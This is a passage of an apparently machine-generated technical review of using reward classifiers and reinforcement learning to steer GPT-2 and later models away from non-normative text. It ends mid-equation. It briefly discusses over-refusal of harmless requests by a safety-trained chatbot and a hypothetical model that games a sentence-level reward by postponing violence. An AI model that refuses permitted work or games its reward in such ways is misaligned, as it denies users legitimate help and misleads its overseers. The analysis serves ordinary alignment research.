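# Steering pretrained language models toward normative text with small amounts of reward data

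## Norms, language models and reward

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. To continue a text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt, and the text it adds is the continuation. If the prompt is "The captain opened the door and", the model produces the kind of text that follows such words in its training data, which may describe a friendly greeting or a shooting. A model that has had no further training, either to follow instructions or to refuse requests, is a base model.

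Reinforcement learning can change which continuations a base model is likely to produce. In *Fine-Tuning a Transformer-Based Language Model to Avoid Generating Non-Normative Text*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) applied it to GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web pages. They wanted the model to generate fewer sentences about behaviour that breaks social norms, but had only a few hundred labelled sentences from the genre they worked in.

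### Where the violence and insults come from

Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, whatever that text describes. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, rated 4.3% of the roughly eight million documents in GPT-2's training corpus as more likely toxic than not, although OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive forums. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates in later corpora. GPT-4o classed between 2.1% and 4.1% of three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three standard sources of pretraining text, as toxic. Another 3.4% to 10.6% discussed a harmful subject without promoting it, as a news report on a riot does.

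These shares are small, but models still often produce such text. Gehman and colleagues took sentence openings that Perspective rated harmless and had GPT-2 continue each one 25 times. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic. CTRL, a model that takes a code specifying the kind of source to imitate, still reached 44% with the code set to Wikipedia. *OPT* (2022), which introduced a 175-billion-parameter model of the same name, reports that the model produced more toxic continuations than two comparable models. It suggests that unmoderated social media text in the training data may be the cause, but nobody retrained the model without that text to check.

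Pretraining on books does not avoid the problem. GPT-1, which OpenAI pretrained on books, wrote something toxic for 60% of the harmless openings, a higher share than GPT-2, and Gehman and colleagues found correspondingly high toxicity in its training corpus. Fiction also depends on conflict, and the antagonist's role is often to break rules. In all kinds of writing, people seldom record the ordinary, so text over-represents unusual events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) discusses this effect as reporting bias. That work concerns likely and unlikely events in general, but it seems fair to extend the idea to norms, since newspapers are more likely to report a stabbing at dinner than a quiet meal.

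More recent base models have the same tendency. Mendu and colleagues gave six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families 10,376 text openings to continue, and 26.7% of the continuations counted as toxic. They had cut each opening at the point most likely to draw out harmful text, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary prompts. The rate was 76% for toxic openings and just under 10% for safe ones.

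### What counts as normative text

Norms are a society's informal and mostly unwritten rules, and breaking one brings disapproval or worse. Peng and colleagues classify an action or a line of dialogue as normative if people would approve of it, or react neutrally, were it to happen in real life. An event is normative if it does no harm and brings no sanction or punishment. Other text is non-normative. In their experiments, GPT-2 generated the sentence "Neelix has allowed Yifay to use his kitchen to prepare the meal", which counts as normative because people would react to it neutrally. "They raise their weapons at her" is non-normative.

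The clause about harm stretches the idea of a norm. Peng and colleagues list car crashes as examples of non-normative text, along with suicides and murder attempts, although a driver who skids on ice has broken no rule. The labels behind their experiments also rest on a slightly different question, whether a behaviour would be surprising in its context. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) asked raters this question in *Learning Norms from Stories*, where they built the classifier that Peng and colleagues used to sort sentences into normative and non-normative. Raters judged science-fiction events by the customs of the fictional world. Surprise and disapproval usually go together, but a soldier who spares a hated enemy may surprise people and still win their approval.

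Breaking a norm differs from being immoral. Wearing pyjamas to a funeral violates a norm, but few people would call it wicked. A society can also accept conduct that deserves condemnation. Frazier and colleagues used *Plotto*, a catalogue of story plots from the 1920s, as a test set, but first had to remove its overtly racist and misogynistic entries, which cut the set from 1,462 plot points to 900. Many of those entries may well have seemed unremarkable to the book's first readers. Frazier and colleagues avoid claims about morality because they consider morals harder to define than norms, and they describe their labels as American.

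Toxic language is only one part of non-normative text. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, which concerns how someone speaks to others. "She poisoned her brother's tea and went up to bed" describes a murder in a courteous tone, so a toxicity detector may well miss it, but a norm classifier should flag it. The percentages for toxic web pages above therefore don't count most of the killing in novels. Gehman and colleagues also cite evidence that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of sentences like "I'm a gay man" because they rely on individual words.

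Sentiment, the last of the four, is the positive or negative feeling that a text expresses. Peng and colleagues scored generated sentences with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that gives words positive or negative scores. "After successfully freeing the farmers, Lyste ordered his men to open fire" scored as positive, but the norm classifier labeled it non-normative. A sentence about disabled spacecraft and a doctor's assignment to investigate scored as negative, but the classifier labeled it normative. The two labels conflicted in nearly half of the sentences they tested, so training a model to write positive text does not by itself teach it to describe acceptable conduct.

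### How reward changes a model

Ordinary training shows the model a finished text and raises the probability of each word in it. Reinforcement learning uses text that the model writes itself. Suppose the prompt is "The guard found a stranger asleep in the storeroom." The model samples one continuation in which the guard kicks the man awake and takes his purse, and another in which the guard fetches him a blanket. A scorer gives the first a 0 and the second a 1. Training then adjusts the weights so that, after that prompt, the words of the first become less likely and the words of the second more likely. Each adjustment has almost no effect, but over thousands of them the shift extends to prompts that were not in the training data, because the same weights produce every continuation.

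The score a text receives is its reward. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy because it chooses among possible words. Policy gradient methods make a sampled text more or less likely according to its reward. Nobody has to write a better continuation, as long as the model sometimes samples one and it gets a higher score. If the model never produces an acceptable continuation of some prompt, these methods can't reinforce one.

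Training uses too many samples for a person to score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) instead trained a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human judgements. Their labellers read an excerpt from a book with four continuations and picked the best, for example the most positive in tone. The reward model learned from these choices and then scored two million continuations sampled from GPT-2 during its training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original's in 88% of evaluations for positive tone and 86% for vivid description.

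Peng and colleagues kept the loop but replaced the scorer with the norm classifier. A non-normative continuation adds a penalty to the training loss, while a normative or neutral one adds none. The loop itself has no built-in standard of right conduct. Frazier and colleagues warn that swapping the positive and negative labels would produce a classifier that could train a model to troll by the same means.

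### Four budgets

"Small amounts of reward data" can describe very different experiments, because reward training uses four kinds of data. Human labels are the judgements that the scorer learns from. Prompts are the openings that the model continues, and they need no labels. Sampled texts are the continuations that the model writes during training, and generating them takes computing time. Domain text is unlabelled writing in the target genre, which researchers often use for ordinary fine-tuning (further next-word training on a smaller body of text) before reward training begins.

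| | Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | Peng and colleagues, norm task |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 5,000 comparisons, each among four continuations | 445 science-fiction sentences, besides a comic strip whose characters supply the labels |
| Prompts | Book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens | Plot-summary sentences, in runs on 3,000 and 24,000 |
| Sampled texts | 2 million | Continuations of the same sentences at every pass |
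| Domain text | BookCorpus, a large collection of books | 445 plot-summary sentences |

In the 2020 experiment, the larger run used 24,000 sentences, about 54 times the number of labelled science-fiction sentences. The extra sentences added no new human judgement because the classifier did all the scoring. The 24,000 figure therefore greatly overstates the amount of human feedback, while the 445 labelled sentences were only part of the training data. Peng and colleagues also used the science-fiction data twice, first for ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 on the 445 sentences and then through a version of the classifier that had learned from the same data.

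Frazier and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 800 hand-picked science-fiction sentences and kept only the 445 on which all the raters agreed. Those 445 labels therefore required about 4,000 individual judgements. Because the filtering removed every sentence that divided the raters, the classifier saw few doubtful cases during its training on this genre.

What counts as a small number of labels depends on the task. In the two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found almost no benefit from using 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000, and evaluators split almost evenly between the resulting models. For summarising articles they used 60,000, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Style may be a favourable case, because a pretrained model already represents the difference between cheerful and gloomy prose and the labels only have to identify that difference.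 Good results on sentiment do not show that norms are equally easy to identify with labels, which would have to be tested.

### Why score text when a model could imitate it

An alternative is to collect exemplary text and continue ordinary training on it. This partly works for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, and the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples fell from 48% to 23%. They could do this because a detector can sort millions of web pages by tone, and many polite pages exist.

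Purely normative stories are much scarcer. Frazier and colleagues found few labelled descriptions of normative behaviour, and stories seldom state the norms they depend on. Filtering ordinary fiction would not help much, because removing the attacks and betrayals from a space adventure, for example, would remove most of its plot. Material written to teach good conduct is also scarce. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) count fewer than 1,000 strips in some twenty years of the children's comic used to train the classifier. A model that imitated these strips would mainly learn to write captions for children. A classifier can instead learn to distinguish normative from non-normative behaviour without adopting the captions' style, and can then apply that distinction to other genres, such as science fiction.

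The argument that normative text is scarce has weakened since 2020, because language models can now generate it. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated almost 15 million documents about how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations, some showing good conduct and others bad. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included about 1% of one kind or the other. On questions with two possible actions, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 45% for a model without added documents. On topics the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The questions concern the conduct of an AI assistant, so the result does not carry over directly to stories about people, but it shows that adding generated text can shift a model's behaviour. Each full training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, although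 adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

A scorer is still much easier to build, and it acts on the sentences a particular model produces, including bad ones that no collection of good examples would contain. But it also loses a lot of detail. Al Nahian and colleagues concede that a simple split between normative and non-normative is a coarse representation of social values. Jumping a queue and killing a guard get the same label, and a model trained on that label receives the same penalty for either.

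## How a small set of labels becomes a reward

*Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so nobody has to label each panel by hand to mark whether the action is acceptable. Frazier and colleagues used the strip to train the classifier that later scored GPT-2's sentences.

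### From captions to a classifier

The strip has run since 1940, and its idea of proper conduct has changed considerably. Frazier and colleagues therefore used only strips from 1995 to 2017, which gave them 1,387 sentences. They labelled a sentence normative if Gallant acts in it and non-normative if Goofus does. They replaced both names with pronouns so that the classifier couldn't use the names to identify the label. They trained the classifier on half of the labelled sentences, just under 700, and tested it on the other half.

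The best version of the classifier started from BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained to fill in missing words. BERT converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small added layer converts that list into two scores, one for each label. Training on the captions adjusts the weights until the right label usually gets the higher score. When the classifier serves as a reward, a sentence gets a 1 if the normative label scores higher and a 0 if the non-normative label does.

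The trained classifier labelled 90.8% of the held-out captions correctly. Pretraining seems to explain much of this, since DPCNN, a sentiment classification network with no pretrained word knowledge, reached 75.4% with the same captions. BERT without training on the strip reached only 61.4%, so the labels also contributed a lot.

Twenty people who judged sentences from the strip agreed with its labels 81.8% of the time. The strip's writers decided the right answers, and BERT was trained on hundreds of their decisions, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understands manners better than people do. As with the science-fiction labels, the raters also judged whether the behaviour was surprising. When they called an action normative, they were right 92.5% of the time, but they recognised only 76.8% of Gallant's actions as normative, perhaps because he is sometimes so polite that his behaviour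 is surprising.

Al Nahian and colleagues trained new classifiers for their 2025 release of the corpus. BERT, trained on 832 captions, labelled 94% of the remaining 555 correctly, compared with 62% for an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier. They also had usable pictures for 819 captions. When trained on 655 of these, BERT reached 73% accuracy, and a model that also received the pictures reached 77%. The smaller training set seems unlikely to fully explain BERT's 21-point drop, so accuracy may depend heavily on which captions are in the test set.

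Some captions also don't fit a single label. In one, a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera is not normative, but owning up to it is, and Al Nahian and colleagues found that their classifiers struggled with cases like this.

### Moving to other kinds of story

A classifier trained on magazine captions is of little use as a reward unless it also works on the kind of text the model will write. Frazier and colleagues tested theirs on *Plotto*, a 1920s catalogue of story plots, and on summaries of science-fiction series and films. In *Plotto*, for example, trying to clear a friend accused of a crime is normative, while forging a friend's name to escape debt is not. They first tested the classifier on each new genre without training it on any labels from that genre (zero-shot transfer), then trained it further on labelled sentences from the genre and tested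 it again.

| Share of labels correct | Always choosing the commoner label | BERT trained on the strip only | BERT trained on the strip and the new genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | about 0.74 | 0.741 | 0.838 |
| Science fiction | about 0.63 | 0.650 | 0.874 |

The guessing rates follow from the precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report. About three quarters of the *Plotto* test items were non-normative, so a program that labelled every plot point non-normative would have matched the strip-trained classifier. On science fiction, the classifier was only about two points better than guessing. Frazier and colleagues still describe the zero-shot results as evidence of a strong prior, meaning a useful starting point for judging behaviour in a new setting.

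Another measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, gives some support for this. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, whichever label is more common. Without new labels, BERT scored 0.338 on *Plotto* and 0.381 on science fiction, so it had carried over something it learned from the strip. A simpler network trained on *Plotto* labels had almost the same accuracy as the strip-trained BERT, 0.737. But its coefficient was only 0.064, because it had learned little except to choose the more common label.

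A coefficient of 0.381 is still weak for a reward. On science fiction, the strip-trained classifier recognised only 53% of the normative events. If it had supplied the reward then, training would have penalised nearly half of the acceptable sentences. After further training on science-fiction labels, it recognised 85% of them, and the coefficient rose to 0.747. The few hundred labels from the target genre therefore accounted for a large part of the classifier's final performance.

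The classifier trained on the strip also transferred poorly to stories about everyday life, as Peng, Li and colleagues found in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020), a fuller account of their GPT-2 experiments. They used ROCstories, a collection of more than 52,000 five-sentence stories about things like going for a jog or taking a test at school, which are much closer to the strip than stories about starships are. Peng and colleagues collected new labels and trained a fresh BERT on those alone, which then labelled 94.6% of held-out sentences correctly. The strip-trained classifier may have transferred poorly partly because most events in ROCstories are neutral, whereas every panel in the strip illustrates good or bad behaviour.

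Peng and colleagues claim that their classifiers transfer well, zero-shot, from sentences written by people to sentences written by GPT-2. Their test did not measure transfer to a new genre, because every norm classifier in it had already learned from labels in its own genre.

### The same classifier in games

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the classifier trained on comic strips, without adding new labels, to influence agents that play text games. Each game offers the agent a list of possible actions and rewards it for completing a task. The classifier scored a crowdworker's short description of each action, and the researchers combined this score with the game's reward or used it to re-rank the agent's choices.

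In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. An agent trained only on the game's reward learned to do this. Two of the three agents that also used the classifier almost always took the longer, peaceful route. In another game, set in a post office, the agent loses points each time it helps a customer or colleague. Only the agent whose choices were re-ranked kept helping, and it earned about 40% of the highest score.

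These results suggest that one norm classifier can serve in several settings, but its scores for individual actions were often strange. On average, it rated annoying one's teammates and shooting the robbers as more normative than not, and walking south as non-normative. Wording also mattered, as the superhero mixed peaceful and violent behaviour with one of three sets of descriptions for the same actions. The paper cites zero-shot accuracies of 83% and 85% for the classifier, but the original results were 74.1% and 65.0%, which fit these odd scores better.

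### What the labelling removed

The accuracies for *Plotto* and science fiction also depend on which sentences stayed in the test. After the racist and misogynistic entries were removed from *Plotto*, five raters judged each of the 900 remaining plot points. Frazier and colleagues then discarded the 345 on which the raters split three to two, leaving 555.

The rule for science fiction was stricter because a single dissenting vote excluded an event, which left 445 of 800 events. Frazier and colleagues had already removed some hard cases before the vote, when they picked the 800 events from 4,592 sentences. They chose events driven by characters and split sentences that contained both normative and non-normative behaviour.

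The vote removed 38% of the plot points and 44% of the science-fiction events, the ones that people found hard to judge. Testing a classifier only on the remaining clear cases makes its accuracy look better than it would on a full sample. If it labels 87.4% of the clear science-fiction events correctly but only half of the disputed ones, its accuracy over all 800 would be about 71%. The same assumption gives about 71% for *Plotto*. Nobody has measured the real figure, and when raters split three to two on a sentence, it is debatable whether a correct label exists.

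Discarding disputed items is a reasonable way to get clean training data, particularly when there is little of it, but it is less reasonable when testing a classifier that will later serve as a reward. A language model in training will write plenty of sentences that people would disagree about, including many that combine a kind act with a cruel one, and the classifier has to score each of them 0 or 1. Training can also push the model towards sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

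### Whose norms the label carries

The labels come from a narrow group of people. The strip's writers decided what American children should do, and the *Plotto* raters were workers based in the United States. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training on material from other societies to capture other norms. But Al Nahian and colleagues note in their paper on games that collections of this kind are not common.

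Even within one country, raters often disagreed. The American raters split three to two on 38% of the plot points, whereas five people voting at random would do so about 62% of the time. Some of these votes were probably careless, and a one-sentence plot summary leaves out much of what a reader would want to know before judging a character. Still, a label that counts as reliable only when Americans nearly all agree is a weak basis for claims about people in general.

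In the 2025 corpus, the disagreement was over which principles, such as being responsible or respecting traditions, each action in the strip upheld or violated. Al Nahian and colleagues chose 27 principles from an existing list of 54 human values and recruited 150 annotators, all from English-speaking countries, to label 400 captions together with their pictures. Three people labeled each caption, and their agreement was 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

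This is moderate agreement about why an action was good or bad. The strip had already determined which it was. Al Nahian and colleagues found that annotators often understood the principles differently, and that one action could fit several of them. Finishing homework before watching television, for example, is both responsible and obedient.

They then gave the task to GPT-4o. The model received a written description of the scene and the action, was told whether the action followed or violated a norm, and named at least two principles. They ran it five times per caption and kept the most frequent answers. In a check of 100 captions, both reviewers accepted at least one of the two principles 93% of the time, but both principles only 61% of the time. This check was easier to pass than the original task because the reviewers judged GPT-4o's suggestions instead of coming up with a principle themselves.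 The new labels are more consistent, but people still disagree about how to read the strip.

Labels from one place can also be wrong elsewhere. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had annotators rank replies to people who wrote about self-harm. Some annotators preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. A reward model trained on these rankings would learn to favour the US number, and its scores would not reveal the mistake.

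Neither the 2019 nor the 2025 project compared how people from different cultures label the same sentences, so how much differences in norms between societies matter for this classifier is unknown. This would be easy to test. Raters in several countries could label the same few hundred plot points, including those on which the American raters split three to two.

### Getting a reward from a model that already knows more

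BERT needed labels from every new genre. Newer methods start from much larger models that have already learned a lot about what people approve of, and use the labelled examples mainly to elicit that knowledge.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers take example replies, some of which meet a criterion and some of which do not, and ask the model whether each one meets it. As the model processes these questions, they record the outputs of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and average them over the examples. They then search for the heads that matter most for the judgement. To score a new reply, they ask the model the same question about it and replace the outputs of those heads with the stored averages. The reward is the probability that the model then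 assigns to "Yes" as the next word.

On RewardBench, a judge has to pick the better of two replies. With at most 130 examples per category, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 72.0% to 77.2%. Twelve examples were enough to reach 76.1%. Putting eight examples in the prompt instead, which is much less work, gave 74.6%.

The results on safety, the category closest to norms, are less convincing. Eight examples in the prompt gave 80.0%, against 78.0% for the activation method with 130 examples. With twelve examples, the activation method reached only 74.3%, slightly below the unmodified model. On LLaVA-OneVision, a second model of the same size, the activation method did better, with 71.0% against 58.7% for examples in the prompt. The paper argues that safety suits the method because a few examples can define it clearly, but this argument needs more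 evidence because the results are so mixed.

The method helped most with a known weakness of model judges, their preference for long answers. With 80 examples of the problem, Qwen chose a correct answer over a longer wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 9% when it was given eight examples in the prompt. LLaVA stayed at 49%, which is no better than chance. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, so it won't work with models available only through an interface that doesn't expose them.

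Another recent paper, *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025), uses "few-shot" much more loosely. It trains a judge on 3,000 human-labelled pairs of answers, nearly seven times the number of labelled science-fiction events. To get more out of each label, the model first gets some training on written reasoning, then compares the two answers in a pair many times, with varied prompts, and explains each verdict. It isn't shown which answer people preferred. The human label is then used to mark each verdict right or wrong.

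Next, they pair every right verdict with every wrong one, so two right verdicts and three wrong ones give six training pairs from a single human label. They also estimate the model's confidence from the perplexity of its explanation, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. A right verdict gets level 2 if confident and 1 if not, and a wrong verdict gets −2 if confident and −1 if not. The weight of a training pair is log(1 + exp(α × d)), where d is the distance between the two levels and α is a constant. With α at 1, a pair of confident verdicts has a weight of about 4.0 and a pair of unconfident ones about 2.1. Training therefore concentrates on raising the probability of confident correct reasoning and lowering that of confident mistakes.

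The resulting judge, based on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, scored 80.4% on RewardBench. A standard reward model trained on the same 3,000 pairs scored 61.2%, but it is a weak baseline because the original Llama scored 65.0% without any reward training, and the standard model did worse than chance (below 50%) on two other benchmarks. The judge's gain of about 15 points over the original Llama is still substantial. Zhao and colleagues also selected their 3,000 pairs for quality from about 80,000, which someone with only 3,000 labels couldn't do. A test on medical questions is closer to a real shortage of data, and there the judge scored 83.0%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 81.0%.

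Both papers evaluate their reward models as judges of chatbot replies. Picking the better of two finished answers is easier than supplying a reward for thousands of rounds of training, and the benchmark results offer little evidence of how well either model would work on stories.

### Writing the norm down

A label marks a sentence as bad but doesn't give the reason, which written rules can supply. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke the desired behaviour of a chatbot down into simple true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgemental language. A language model grades each reply by estimating the probability that each statement is true. Rules then determine which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for a given type of request. When the chatbot should refuse, for instance, a brief apology with a clear refusal is ideal, a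 refusal with a lecture is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.

The reward adds these judgements to the score of an ordinary reward model that has learned only what people find helpful:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the reply is judgemental, and each w is a weight. There are between 18 and 23 of these numbers, depending on the type of request. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write good and bad replies to the same prompts. Because they had specified the qualities each reply should have, they already knew how the replies should rank and needed no human labels for this step.

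The researchers improved the grader's instructions by hand, using only 518 replies labelled by people. The largest grader model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly. Reinforcement learning then used about 6,700 conversations as prompts. The trained chatbot scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a chatbot trained on human safety feedback. The two chatbots were about equally safe, but the one trained on human feedback refused many more harmless requests.

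The 518 labels don't account for all the human effort, though. The method also requires an existing helpfulness reward model trained on its own human comparisons, a model that detects unsafe content, and a detailed policy that people have already agreed on. A chatbot trained only to be helpful scored 95.8 on the same measure, so the rules added 1.3 points to an already high score.

For norms in stories, the main advantage of this approach is that it can make distinctions that a single label can't. A grader could check one statement about whether a character jumps a queue and another about whether a character kills someone, with a much larger penalty for the killing. People can also read the rules and correct them. If the rules favour an American hotline, someone can rewrite a sentence, whereas human rankings would need relabelling. But Mu and colleagues wrote rules for how an assistant should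 answer requests, and they did not test whether a grader can judge fictional characters' behaviour equally well. Someone also has to decide what the rules say, which they leave outside the scope of their work.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, uses the term "rule-based reward" in a second sense, for automatic checks such as whether an answer has the required format. DeepSeek used such checks to train its reasoning model R1. A program can check the format of an answer or the solution to a sum, but it can't check in the same way whether a betrayal was acceptable, so rules about norms still depend on a model's judgement.

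A model can also write the rules itself. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The model generates more requests of both kinds and drafts a guideline for telling them apart. It applies the guideline, is given up to eight harmful requests that it wrongly answered and eight harmless ones that it wrongly refused, and revises the guideline. After four revisions, it keeps the version that scores best on a separate set of requests. Wang and colleagues put the guideline in the prompt or train the model on examples that follow it. They don't use it as a reward, although a grader could apply such a guideline the way Mu and colleagues apply theirs.

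With the guideline in the prompt, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gained between 20.0 and 45.5 points on a combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter model gained much less and did better with a fixed prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. Part of the problem was that the guideline it had written allowed clearly fictional requests, and people who want harmful instructions often ask for them as a story. When the small model used the 8-billion-parameter model's guideline instead, its score on one of the two test sets rose from 77.6 to 92.8.

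The better guideline was for the model to refuse requests that simulate unethical actions, even in a fictional context. That works for an assistant whose users disguise their requests as fiction, but it would be a poor rule for scoring fiction itself, where characters often act unethically.

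## How the reward changes what the model writes

A normative classifier gives each continuation a 1 or a 0, and a grader with written rules gives it a finer score. Training has to convert the finished text's score into changes to the model's weights. The exact formula matters because a wrong sign teaches the model the opposite of what the labels were meant to teach.

### The policy gradient

Suppose the model is given the prompt "A stranger dropped his papers, and the clerk" and has only three possible continuations: the clerk helps the stranger (probability 0.5), insults him (0.3) or walks away (0.2). The classifier gives a reward of 1 for helping, 0 for insulting and 1 for walking away, because walking away is neutral and neutral text counts as normative.

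If π(y) is the probability of a continuation y and r(y) is its reward, the average reward over many samples is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

where Σ means adding up over all the continuations. Training should move the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient of J, written ∇J. The rewards are fixed numbers, so only the probabilities respond to the weights, and ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). A real model has far too many possible continuations for anyone to compute this sum. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and substituting this gives

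∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

Each term is now weighted by π(y), so the sum is an average over texts that the model writes, and a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. Each sample moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes that sample more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. The formula doesn't contain the gradient of the reward, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number, including a person or a classifier that only outputs 0 or 1.

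Subtracting the same number b, the baseline, from every reward makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update. The average stays the same because the extra term is b × Σ ∇π(y), which is zero since the probabilities always add up to 1. The adjusted reward is called the advantage. With the mean reward of 0.7 as the baseline, helping and walking away each get a weight of +0.3 and the insult gets −0.7. Without a baseline, a sampled insult would have a weight of 0 and change nothing, so insults would become rarer only when the model sampled something else.

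The model computes a raw score for each option, called the logit, and converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The gradient with respect to the logit of y is therefore π(y) × (r(y) − 0.7). One exact step of size 1 raises the logit for helping by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the logit for walking away by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and lowers the logit for the insult by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The step multiplies the old probabilities by e^0.15, e^0.06 and e^−0.21, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Helping rises from 50% to 56.0% and walking away from 20% to 20.5%, while the insult falls from 30% to 23.5%. A second step would lower the insult to 18.7%.

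Helping and walking away had the same reward. Helping gained more probability only because the clerk helped more often to begin with.

A real continuation consists of many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the same advantage applies to every token. If the model writes "looked up from his desk and called him an idiot", training makes "looked up from his desk" less likely along with the insult. Those words also appear in friendly continuations, where training makes them more likely, so the effect on them roughly cancels out over many samples, though it may not with few.

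### Staying close to the original model

If training keeps taking such steps, the insult's probability approaches zero, as intended. But a model that answered every prompt with "They went home" would also earn the maximum reward if the classifier labels that sentence normative. The average reward J doesn't measure grammar, variety or relevance to the prompt.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. If p(y) is the reference probability,

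KL(π, p) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / p(y))

This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximises J − β KL(π, p), where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The best possible answer to this problem has a simple form:

π*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the formula by solving it for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / p(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

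The optimum therefore takes the old probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that depends only on its reward, and rescales them. In the example:

| | Helps | Insults | Walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one gradient step, no penalty | 56.0% | 23.5% | 20.5% |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 61.7% | 13.6% | 24.7% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 67.5% | 5.5% | 27.0% |

Helping is 2.5 times as likely as walking away in the original model. This ratio stays the same at the optimum for any β, because both continuations have a reward of 1 and their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. A binary reward can make bad conduct rare, but it can't make the model prefer good conduct to neutral conduct. If walking away had a reward of 0.5 instead, the optimum at β = 0.5 would be 81.4% helping, 12.0% walking away and 6.6% insults. This would require labels that distinguish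 good from neutral conduct, which the normative classifier by design does not provide.

We can also use the formula to judge whether a model has drifted further than it had to. Removing the insult completely, while keeping the other two continuations in proportion, gives a KL of −log 0.7, or about 0.36 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). With a binary reward, the model needs no larger KL than this to get the maximum reward on this prompt. If 70% of a model's continuations were acceptable at the start and its KL after training is 5 nats, most of the change was not needed to avoid the other 30%. The model may have become repetitive, or it may have learned to write a type of sentence that the classifier mislabels as acceptable.

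### The GPT-2 training loop of 2020

After ordinary fine-tuning on text from the target genre, Peng and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the reward in a repeated cycle. The program gave GPT-2 a sentence from the corpus, sampled a continuation of 60 tokens and cut it at the first punctuation mark. If the classifier labelled the remaining text non-normative, the program added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The penalty shrank as training went on.

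Cutting the text after the first sentence suits a classifier trained on single sentences, but it also limits what the classifier can penalize. If GPT-2 writes "The clerk smiled. Then he set fire to the papers", the classifier labels only the first sentence. A model could in principle learn to delay violence until the second sentence without losing reward.

Peng and colleagues froze most of the attention weights and trained only one of the 12 attention heads. Their loss has no KL term, so this freezing is one of the few things that keep the model near its starting point. It is a cruder restraint than a KL penalty, which directly measures the change in the text's probabilities. Freezing limits which weights can change, but not how much the text can change.

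In the October 2020 version, the penalty shrinks through a factor β = 1 − 0.05i, where i increases as training proceeds, so that it reaches zero at i = 20. A falling penalty makes some sense if the early rounds produce most of the change and later ones risk damaging the model's fluency. This β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty, and the loss has no term that keeps the model close to its original probabilities.

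### What the published equations would do

The ordinary loss for a text of n words is the mean word loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log π(wₜ | earlier words)

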